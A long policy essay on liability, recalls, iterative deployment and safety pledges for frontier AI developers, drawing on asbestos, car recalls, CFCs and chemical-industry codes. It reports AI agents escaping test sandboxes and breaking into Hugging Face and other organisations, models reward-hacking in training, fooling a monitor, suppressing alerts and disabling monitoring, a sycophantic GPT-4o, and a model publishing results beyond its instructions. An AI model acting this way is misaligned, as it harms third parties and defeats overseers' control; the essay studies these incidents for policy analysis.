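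Suppose an accident has a 10 percent chance of doing 100 billion dollars of damage, and a 2 billion dollar precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 5 billion of expected damage, so society should want it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. The precaution then saves the firm an expected 5 percent of its assets, so the firm will buy it only if it owns more than 40 billion. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves an expected 10 percent of its assets, and any firm with more than 20 billion will buy it.

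Negligence therefore works better for poorer firms, but only if a court can determine what proper care would have been. That is difficult with frontier models because they have few settled safety standards.

Frontier developers are worth a great deal, but much of their value depends on investors' expectations of future profits. A catastrophe traced to a developer would destroy those expectations, so *W* would shrink just when victims needed it. In the worst outcome, no court would survive to hear a claim, so the expected legal cost would be zero and the only deterrent would be the developers' own exposure to the disaster.

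Insurance is one possible remedy. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect the firm, charge more for risky conduct or refuse cover. But an insured firm has less to lose from carelessness, which economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm on balance when accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than customers, since customers already punish a firm for faulty products. Trout expects suitable cover for AI to appear only if governments require it, and favours a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though other organisations funded the research.

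### The Hugging Face incident

AI seems to be at the opposite extreme from asbestos, because a model can do harm within hours and leave a detailed electronic record. OpenAI's accident of July 2026 is the best-documented test of this idea. The company had reduced the usual safeguards on several models to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test.

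OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, adds the alert in June:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
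- On July 5, after an outage, the security team began cleaning up the affected system. Its leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing later resumed.
- By July 8 the agents had got out again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.
- On July 16, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.
- On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and the next day staff connected it to Hugging Face.
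- On July 21, OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible.

About two weeks passed between the second escape and the public explanation, so *t* was far shorter than for asbestos. But Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams made contact. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, later told a conference that staff had not realised the models were out a second time until Hugging Face announced the hack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the FBI also knew before OpenAI did.

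Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI identified the agent as its own from its records. A developer with poorer records, or one less willing to disclose what it found, might have left the attack unexplained. The missed warnings also look like the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe, since one team had seen the problem in May but the people handling the July outage did not understand it.

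The direct cost to OpenAI was small. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that by early August OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Some of that may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also slowed its research and delayed a model, which probably cost it more than the investigation did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to give Hugging Face's users $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Neither demand was a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Forlini adds that OpenAI's handling of the incident could affect its share price when it goes public.

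Lawsuits followed the Hugging Face hack within months. A public interest group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

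The chance *a* in the formula covers two steps. Somebody must identify the company, and a court must then hold it liable. Identification took days in this case. Liability is less certain, because the law has not settled whether an agent that acts against its developer's wishes counts as an extension of the company. Asbestos victims faced the same two steps, but identification alone could take decades.

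### What Anthropic found in its own records

On July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team that was watching its systems.

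The first search also missed some runs, including a break-in from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search turned up no further case as serious.

| Break-in | When it began | Who discovered it | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
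| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | July 20 |
| Three by Claude models | April, for the earliest | Anthropic | July 24 |
| One by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic | August |

These break-ins took hours or days, but Anthropic took months to discover them, and did so only because another company's accident prompted it to look. A victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't sue over it. If *a* is only 0.1, a firm expects to pay about 10 percent of the damage however quickly the harm occurs. Anthropic raised its own expected cost by searching its records and telling the victims. A purely calculating firm would have had some reason not to search, though it would also have had to consider the consequences if somebody else found out first.

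It was also unclear what to blame. An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation it withdrew that judgement. The models had discounted strong evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta said that one of its models had broken into a real company during a test run by the same contractor. When several parties contribute to an accident, each can blame the others, as the asbestos makers could before the ruling in Borel's case.

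### Gradual harm to users

Other harms from AI do resemble the old pattern. Some families say that months of daily conversations with a chatbot deepened a relative's delusions or encouraged suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI answered that a full reading of the conversations showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used the product and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

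Blame is hard to establish here for a different reason than it was with asbestos. Mesothelioma has almost no common cause besides asbestos, so patients could usually identify the cause but often couldn't name the manufacturer. Raine's parents know which company's chatbot their son used and have its words in writing, but they must prove that it caused his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will be decided on causation. It adds that courts may not treat a chatbot as a "product", since they have usually regarded software as a service.

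Statistics alone would rarely help such a family. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 100 people in a large group of users would have killed themselves without the chatbot, and that 120 do so with it. The chatbot has caused 20 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 120 is only one in six. On that evidence all 120 families would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 20 deaths. The statistics would be enough only if the product more than doubled the number of deaths. A user's written conversations with the chatbot can strengthen or weaken an individual case, and both sides in the Raine case rely on them.

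The courts have moved slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases about ChatGPT and mental health be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

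A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, has let another case proceed, about a man who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Seeborg pointed out that the plaintiffs must show different things about Adams's death than about her son's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A chatbot might have encouraged one kind of violence and not the other, so a single conversation history can raise separate questions of causation.

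State governments may avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. To win on such a charge, a state generally has to show that the company misled the public, which is easier than showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

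For about forty years, cigarette makers defeated nearly all lawsuits by individual smokers, often by blaming the smokers' choices. The companies settled in 1998, after states sued to recover the money they had spent treating smokers. States have now sued OpenAI too. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the eight suits followed an 18-billion-dollar settlement by Meta over children's safety.

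The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has a separate count about the company's testing of agents. So a sudden accident can make it easier to sue over slow harm, because it forces a company to publish facts about its safety practices that plaintiffs would otherwise have to uncover themselves.

If harm to chatbot users leads to payment after two years and *a* is 0.3, the formula gives an expected cost of about 26 percent of the damage, far above the figure for asbestos but far below the one for a visible hack. Some of the alleged effects could take much longer to establish. Bernard and Hendrix mention damage to critical thinking, which might become clear only when today's children are adults. By then, schools, phones and other companies' chatbots would also have influenced how they think.

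### Faults that appear only when a model has more power

A model can also have a fault long before the fault causes harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI discovered that agents had increasingly probed for ways around the rules during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible. The training had sometimes rewarded them for it, as when one agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate and received a high score. The cheating harmed nobody at that stage and looked like good performance.

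Anthropic had seen and publicly reported milder forms of its models' biased reasoning and recklessness, but it did not learn from its pre-release tests how serious they could become. These faults caused real damage when a model had an aggressive task, an open internet connection and, in the incidents Anthropic studied, between 10 and 34 hours to work. When Anthropic later simulated part of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation, partly because the models' output always expressed a belief that the setting was simulated.

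Some faults in AI models may be harder to find than early asbestos disease. Merewether could detect lung damage by examining asbestos workers who were still on the job. Carlsmith worries about models that would misbehave only when they have more freedom, and such a model may cause no visible harm until someone gives it that freedom.

A model can also mislead the people or programs watching it. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on its incidents, the software missed the worst one because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. According to Bonta's complaint against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to interfere more directly, by suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring.

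A hidden fault can do more damage as customers trust the model with more. For example, a developer with assets of 100 billion dollars might have a model with a fault that could do 1 billion dollars of damage while the model only helps programmers. Based on the figures for fast, traceable harm, the developer would expect to pay for 89 percent of that damage. If the same model later runs the computer systems of thousands of companies, the fault might do a trillion dollars of damage. The developer's expected bill would be a hundred times larger, but would cover only 9 percent of the damage.

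## Fast updates, rollbacks and releases that cannot be undone

A developer can limit the damage from a hidden fault by finding and repairing it early. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the model's instructions, restore an earlier version or shut off access within hours, for every customer at once. Optimists infer that AI developers can recover from mistakes that earlier firms could not, and that they will learn from small failures to avoid large ones.

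### The case for learning by release

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer that expects such a jump can prepare only by practising on weaker models, so it should treat even those with great caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because real use reveals threats and gives society time to adapt.

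OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that tracks the model's work across a whole task instead of checking single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

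Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argues that people predict so badly that they have to develop new technologies by trial and error. He lists failed prophecies, such as Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were three to one against humanity surviving the century. He also quotes Sam Altman's hope that deploying weaker versions first will minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. But if nobody can predict how AI will fail, the first serious failure may be too large to learn from.

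OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may have to restrict a riskier system to trusted users or release only tools made by that system. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks that the assumption of gradual progress is far too strong and that AI has already made several sudden jumps.

### Recalling a car and rolling back a model

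When an American car maker finds a safety defect, it must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and mail a letter to owners within 60 days, even if no repair is ready. Owners then have to bring in their cars. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports a repair rate of 65.8 percent for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, after at least five quarters of reporting. The rate is about 87 percent for vehicles up to three years old, but older cars change hands and the letters don't always reach the new owners. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not have been getting its notices.

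Delays in offering a repair also discourage owners from getting their cars fixed. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), makers can expect to fix roughly 80 percent of the cars if they offer a repair within 60 days and about half if they take a year, and a few took nearly 500 days.

Software recalls can leave far fewer products unrepaired. In 2024 Tesla recalled 1.85 million cars because their software might not detect an unlatched hood. Tesla can update almost all its software remotely, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that few of these cars remained unrepaired.

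OpenAI was even faster to correct a fault in GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. In April 2025 an update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

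| Correction | Time until a fix was available | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Typical US vehicle recall | Usually up to 60 days, occasionally more than a year | About 66% after at least five quarters |
| Tesla's hood software | By late September 2024, when owner notices began | 90% by the first report in October 2024, 99% by July 2026 |
| GPT-4o update | Three days for a partial fix, five for a full rollback | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT |

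OpenAI's tests had missed the fault partly because none of its launch checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

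The training had also rewarded the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, much as Boeing had found each extension of MCAS acceptable. User feedback therefore probably helped to cause the fault and then helped to get it through testing. Wider use exposed the fault within days, but a developer that relies on user feedback may be slow to notice faults that users like.

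OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. This is good evidence for iterative deployment, since a fairly small failure led to a stricter standard. But the rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

### When customers want the old model back

OpenAI met far more resistance when it withdrew GPT-4o altogether. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and began removing older models from ChatGPT with no notice period (Willison, 2025). One Reddit post accusing the company of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that customers were leaving. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

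*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and about 13 percent described work that depended on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with a newer product, not responding to an emergency, so the episode doesn't show what it would do with a model it thought was catastrophic. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The company still kept GPT-4o available for another six months. In September 2025 it confirmed a partial safety measure, which let ChatGPT switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model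 the user had chosen.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, according to OpenAI (2026), and the company had given its newer models more of the warmth that people missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users still tried to build their own versions. OpenAI could have switched the model off in a day, but found it commercially easier to wait until hardly anyone was using it. A developer that discovers a serious fault in a popular model may not be able to wait six months to withdraw it.

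### What a developer cannot take back

A developer can't roll back a model once other people have copies. Paul Roetzer, the founder of Marketing AI Institute, said that if GPT-4o had been open, OpenAI could not have reversed the update that made it flatter users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it and, unlike a car maker, has no list of registered owners. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI says developers should consider such changes before sharing a model's weights.

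Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a physical equivalent. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded gasoline, and his colleagues developed them in 1928 as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit their production. But nobody could collect the gas already in the air. One common type, CFC-12, lasts about a century on average, so the share remaining after *t* years is roughly e^(−*t*/100). About two-thirds of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1987 is still in the atmosphere, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s.

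Model weights are worse than CFCs in that they don't decay and people can keep copying them after the developer stops distributing them. But a downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, and most users eventually move to a better one. The ozone agreement also shows that stopping further releases is worthwhile even when nobody can reverse the earlier ones. With AI, this would require many developers to stop. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available.

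Theft creates the same problem even if the developer never decides to release the weights. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may learn of the theft late or never. The thief also gets the model without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers.

A hosted model can do irreversible things too. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to post the results of one experiment only on the company's internal Slack, but it also published them on the public site of a competition to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the submission while being tested by an outside company. The leak seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled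 the information if it had been dangerous.

Rivals' responses are equally hard to reverse. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google hurried to launch a competing chatbot. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT a year later, Google's product would have remained, along with the investment and customers it had attracted.

### How easy repair lowers the standard

Quick correction also affects the decision to release. Suppose a firm suspects a fault, and further testing would find it but cost the firm *D* in lost time. Let *f* be the chance that the fault exists, *h* the daily cost of the fault to the firm after release, and *T* the number of days until the firm can fix it. A calculating firm releases immediately if

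*f* × *h* × *T* < *D*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing now is worth 10 million dollars (*D*) and a fault costs 4 million dollars a day (*h*) until it is fixed. A car maker that needs 250 days to fix a fault (*T*) will release only if the chance of a fault (*f*) is below 1 percent, while a developer that needs five days will release if it is below 50 percent. At those limits, the expected cost of the fault is 10 million dollars in both cases. The faster firm can therefore release products that are much more likely to be faulty, and if it goes all the way to its limit, the public is no safer. If the harm is permanent, a fix does not end it, so setting *T* to five days gives the wrong answer. The developer may not know whether a fault is of this kind.

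Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled this choice for ordinary software. The later *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later* explains that a patch costs about the same to make however many customers need it, so a vendor has reason to release a buggier product early and repair it once the market has grown. When two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but invests more in patches. Arora and colleagues partly defend early release because customers get to use the product sooner, and a monopolist waits longer than is best for society. This defence is stronger for bugs that mainly annoy buyers than for faults that hurt other people.

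Developers that host their own models have another reason to be careful. *Research Note—Patching the Cloud* notes that a vendor running software on its own servers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. Bearing more of that cost raises *h* in the inequality, though hosting also shortens *T*.

There is some evidence that people in industry think this way. Florian Rohde, a former validation manager at Tesla, described a mindset there that "you can fix fast so you can take a higher risk" (Bellon, Jin and Shepardson, 2022). Tesla had recently recalled a driving feature that let some cars roll through stop signs illegally, and used a software update to disable it. The update protected people from then on, but pedestrians and other drivers had already been exposed to the feature without agreeing to it. Rohde's remark is one former employee's impression, and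 Tesla did not respond to the reporters.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, saw a similar danger in the company's statement on iterative deployment. He argued that it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Seven weeks later, OpenAI released the flattering update despite its testers' vague unease, which would not have counted as evidence under such a standard. By September 2026, however, OpenAI had introduced a mandatory alignment test for its Astra model before wider internal use. Lehane also wrote that the company would slow or stop systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. A developer can therefore become stricter about releases after a failure, even though easy repair encourages laxer standards.

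### What forty safe releases can show

A developer may also point to its record. Suppose it has released 40 models without a catastrophe. If each release independently carried the same risk *p*, the chance of *n* safe releases in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly look for the *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

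(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With 40 safe releases, the upper bound is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. The true risk may be far lower, but the count alone isn't enough to show that. The developer would need 300 safe releases to lower the bound to 1 percent.

*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's twenty-fifth mission. The 24 safe missions before it gave an upper bound of 12.5 percent on the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight. That was compatible with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 but did almost nothing to support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 safe flights.

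The rule assumes that the risk stays the same, as it might for repeated flights of one aircraft design. Developers release new models because they can do more than the old ones. In the following invented example, the first release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk grows by 30 percent with each release:

| Safe releases so far | Upper bound from the rule of three | Actual risk of the next release |
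|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 45 | 6.7% | 13% |
| 50 | 6% | 50% |

The bound keeps falling while the risk rises, so the record looks most reassuring just before the most dangerous release. Nobody knows whether real risks grow like this, and better safeguards could shrink them, which would make the bound too pessimistic. But OpenAI's long-running model shows how a new ability can make an old record irrelevant. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical barrier, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around it. Years of safe use had not tested whether the barriers would stop a persistent model.

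Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat past deployments as precedent rather than proof, and require separate safety evidence for each more capable generation. The last model would be a better guide to the next if ability increased gradually, so the value of past deployments as evidence depends heavily on OpenAI's assumption of continuous progress. Even then, a small increase could get a model past a barrier that had stopped every earlier one.

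### Which failures iteration can catch

The number of trials depends on the kind of failure. A model can flatter someone in any conversation, so a day's use of ChatGPT gives OpenAI millions of chances to measure the problem. OpenAI can then change the model and measure again. The same method works for inaccurate answers, needless refusals and common tricks for getting around a filter. Each case does limited harm, and a fix reaches everyone who uses the hosted model.

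Iteration helps less with information that one person can misuse. If a model gives someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, the developer can block later requests, but that person keeps the instructions. The developer would have to find this weakness through tests and restricted access, because the first evidence from public use could be a catastrophic attack.

How well developers can respond to break-ins by their agents depends heavily on whether anyone notices them. OpenAI found that training its long-running model against tests based on real incidents made the model safer in use, so discovered failures did lead to improvement. But OpenAI published that result on July 20, 2026, the same day its staff connected the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise could not learn from its own models' break-ins until it discovered them.

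Iteration helps least with the kind of model Carlsmith worries about, which behaves well until it has enough power to do lasting damage. Millions of ordinary conversations would not test for that failure, because the only relevant cases are models that have had such power, and there may have been none. A developer could still learn something from simulations or from giving the model a little more freedom at a time, unless the model recognised the test.

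The developer of an open-weight model has to learn what it can about the model before publishing it. It could first run the model as a hosted service for several months, while it can still withdraw it. That would help it find common faults, but would reveal little about what people might do after retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

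## Safety pledges and industry codes

A developer that learns from its releases also has to be willing to stop when it learns something bad, and several frontier developers have promised in writing to do so. A safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law requires. If careful companies are more likely to make pledges, a pledge helps forecasters predict a company's conduct even if it changes nothing. If making the pledge also changes what the company does, it reduces the danger itself. The chemical industry has some of the best data on both possibilities, because American plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987.

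### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. A careful company therefore couldn't protect its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

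Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but the codes set no level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The industry association could expel persistent offenders, but at the time of the study it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors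 may punish one another.

King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same line of business. A firm's relative performance improved if its facilities became cleaner by this comparison.

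Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, but over six years it would add up to about a third of the typical spread between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, so they are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

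The study also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. A member could therefore have credited Responsible Care with its falling emissions, even though the improvement was at least as fast among non-members.

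Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, did more to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used factors that predict membership, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant owned by a non-member. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year, so the increase is equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

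A safety code can make companies behave worse if it hides the differences between them. King and Lenox describe such a code as a possible "smoke screen". When every member displays the same badge, regulators and campaigners can't easily identify the laggards, which share the good reputation without making the effort. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed accepted practice, so membership works like insurance and creates the same moral hazard.

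### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached almost the opposite conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covers 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a 69.3 percent reduction. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar ones owned by non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100.

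The larger estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction for who joined. In slides on *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. Their model implies that without the programme the members' rate would have been 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That is possible, since members ran bigger and more hazardous operations. But the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

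If the difference between accidents and pollution is real, costs could explain it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can prevent many accidents mainly by getting its managers to pay attention. Responsible Care encouraged this, since chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings. Workers cooperate because they are the ones who would get hurt, and the company saves on liability and insurance. To cut pollution, a company has to buy equipment or redesign its production process. Many of the chemicals in the emissions reports were also unregulated, so cutting them earned the company little. The harm from a chronic pollutant is also slower and harder to trace to its source than the harm from an explosion. The code seems to have worked best where members already had their own reasons to comply.

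Critics had blamed the lack of outside inspection, and from 2005 the association required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khaneha, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

King is more hopeful. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the association responded to his research with Lenox by changing the programme's leadership, adding verification and creating a disciplinary system. He also reports later evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Vidovic and colleagues measured emissions directly, so their result is more relevant to whether the air got cleaner. Certification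 may have done little because the codes prescribed management practices rather than emission levels, so inspectors could enforce only those practices.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities built a much stricter system. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know where to look for problems. INPO grades each plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It also costs the operator money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

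The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could end nuclear power for all of them, so each had a stake in how the worst plant was run. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect it by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem. That would have been a poor strategy for the utilities, because publicity could hardly have protected their reputation after a second meltdown.

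A federal regulator also backed INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That judgment is hard to test because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because federal rules also became stricter after 1979.

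Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few and have reason to fear that one company's accident will bring regulation for all. But most utilities had regional monopolies, so they could teach a neighbour to run its reactor better without losing customers. An AI developer that helps a rival become safer may lose business to it.

### When a promise binds

These cases suggest a simple rule for a firm that calculates. Let *c* be the cost of keeping a promise, *d* the chance that someone notices a breach and acts on it, and *s* what the firm then loses. The firm keeps the promise if

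*c* < *d* × *s*.

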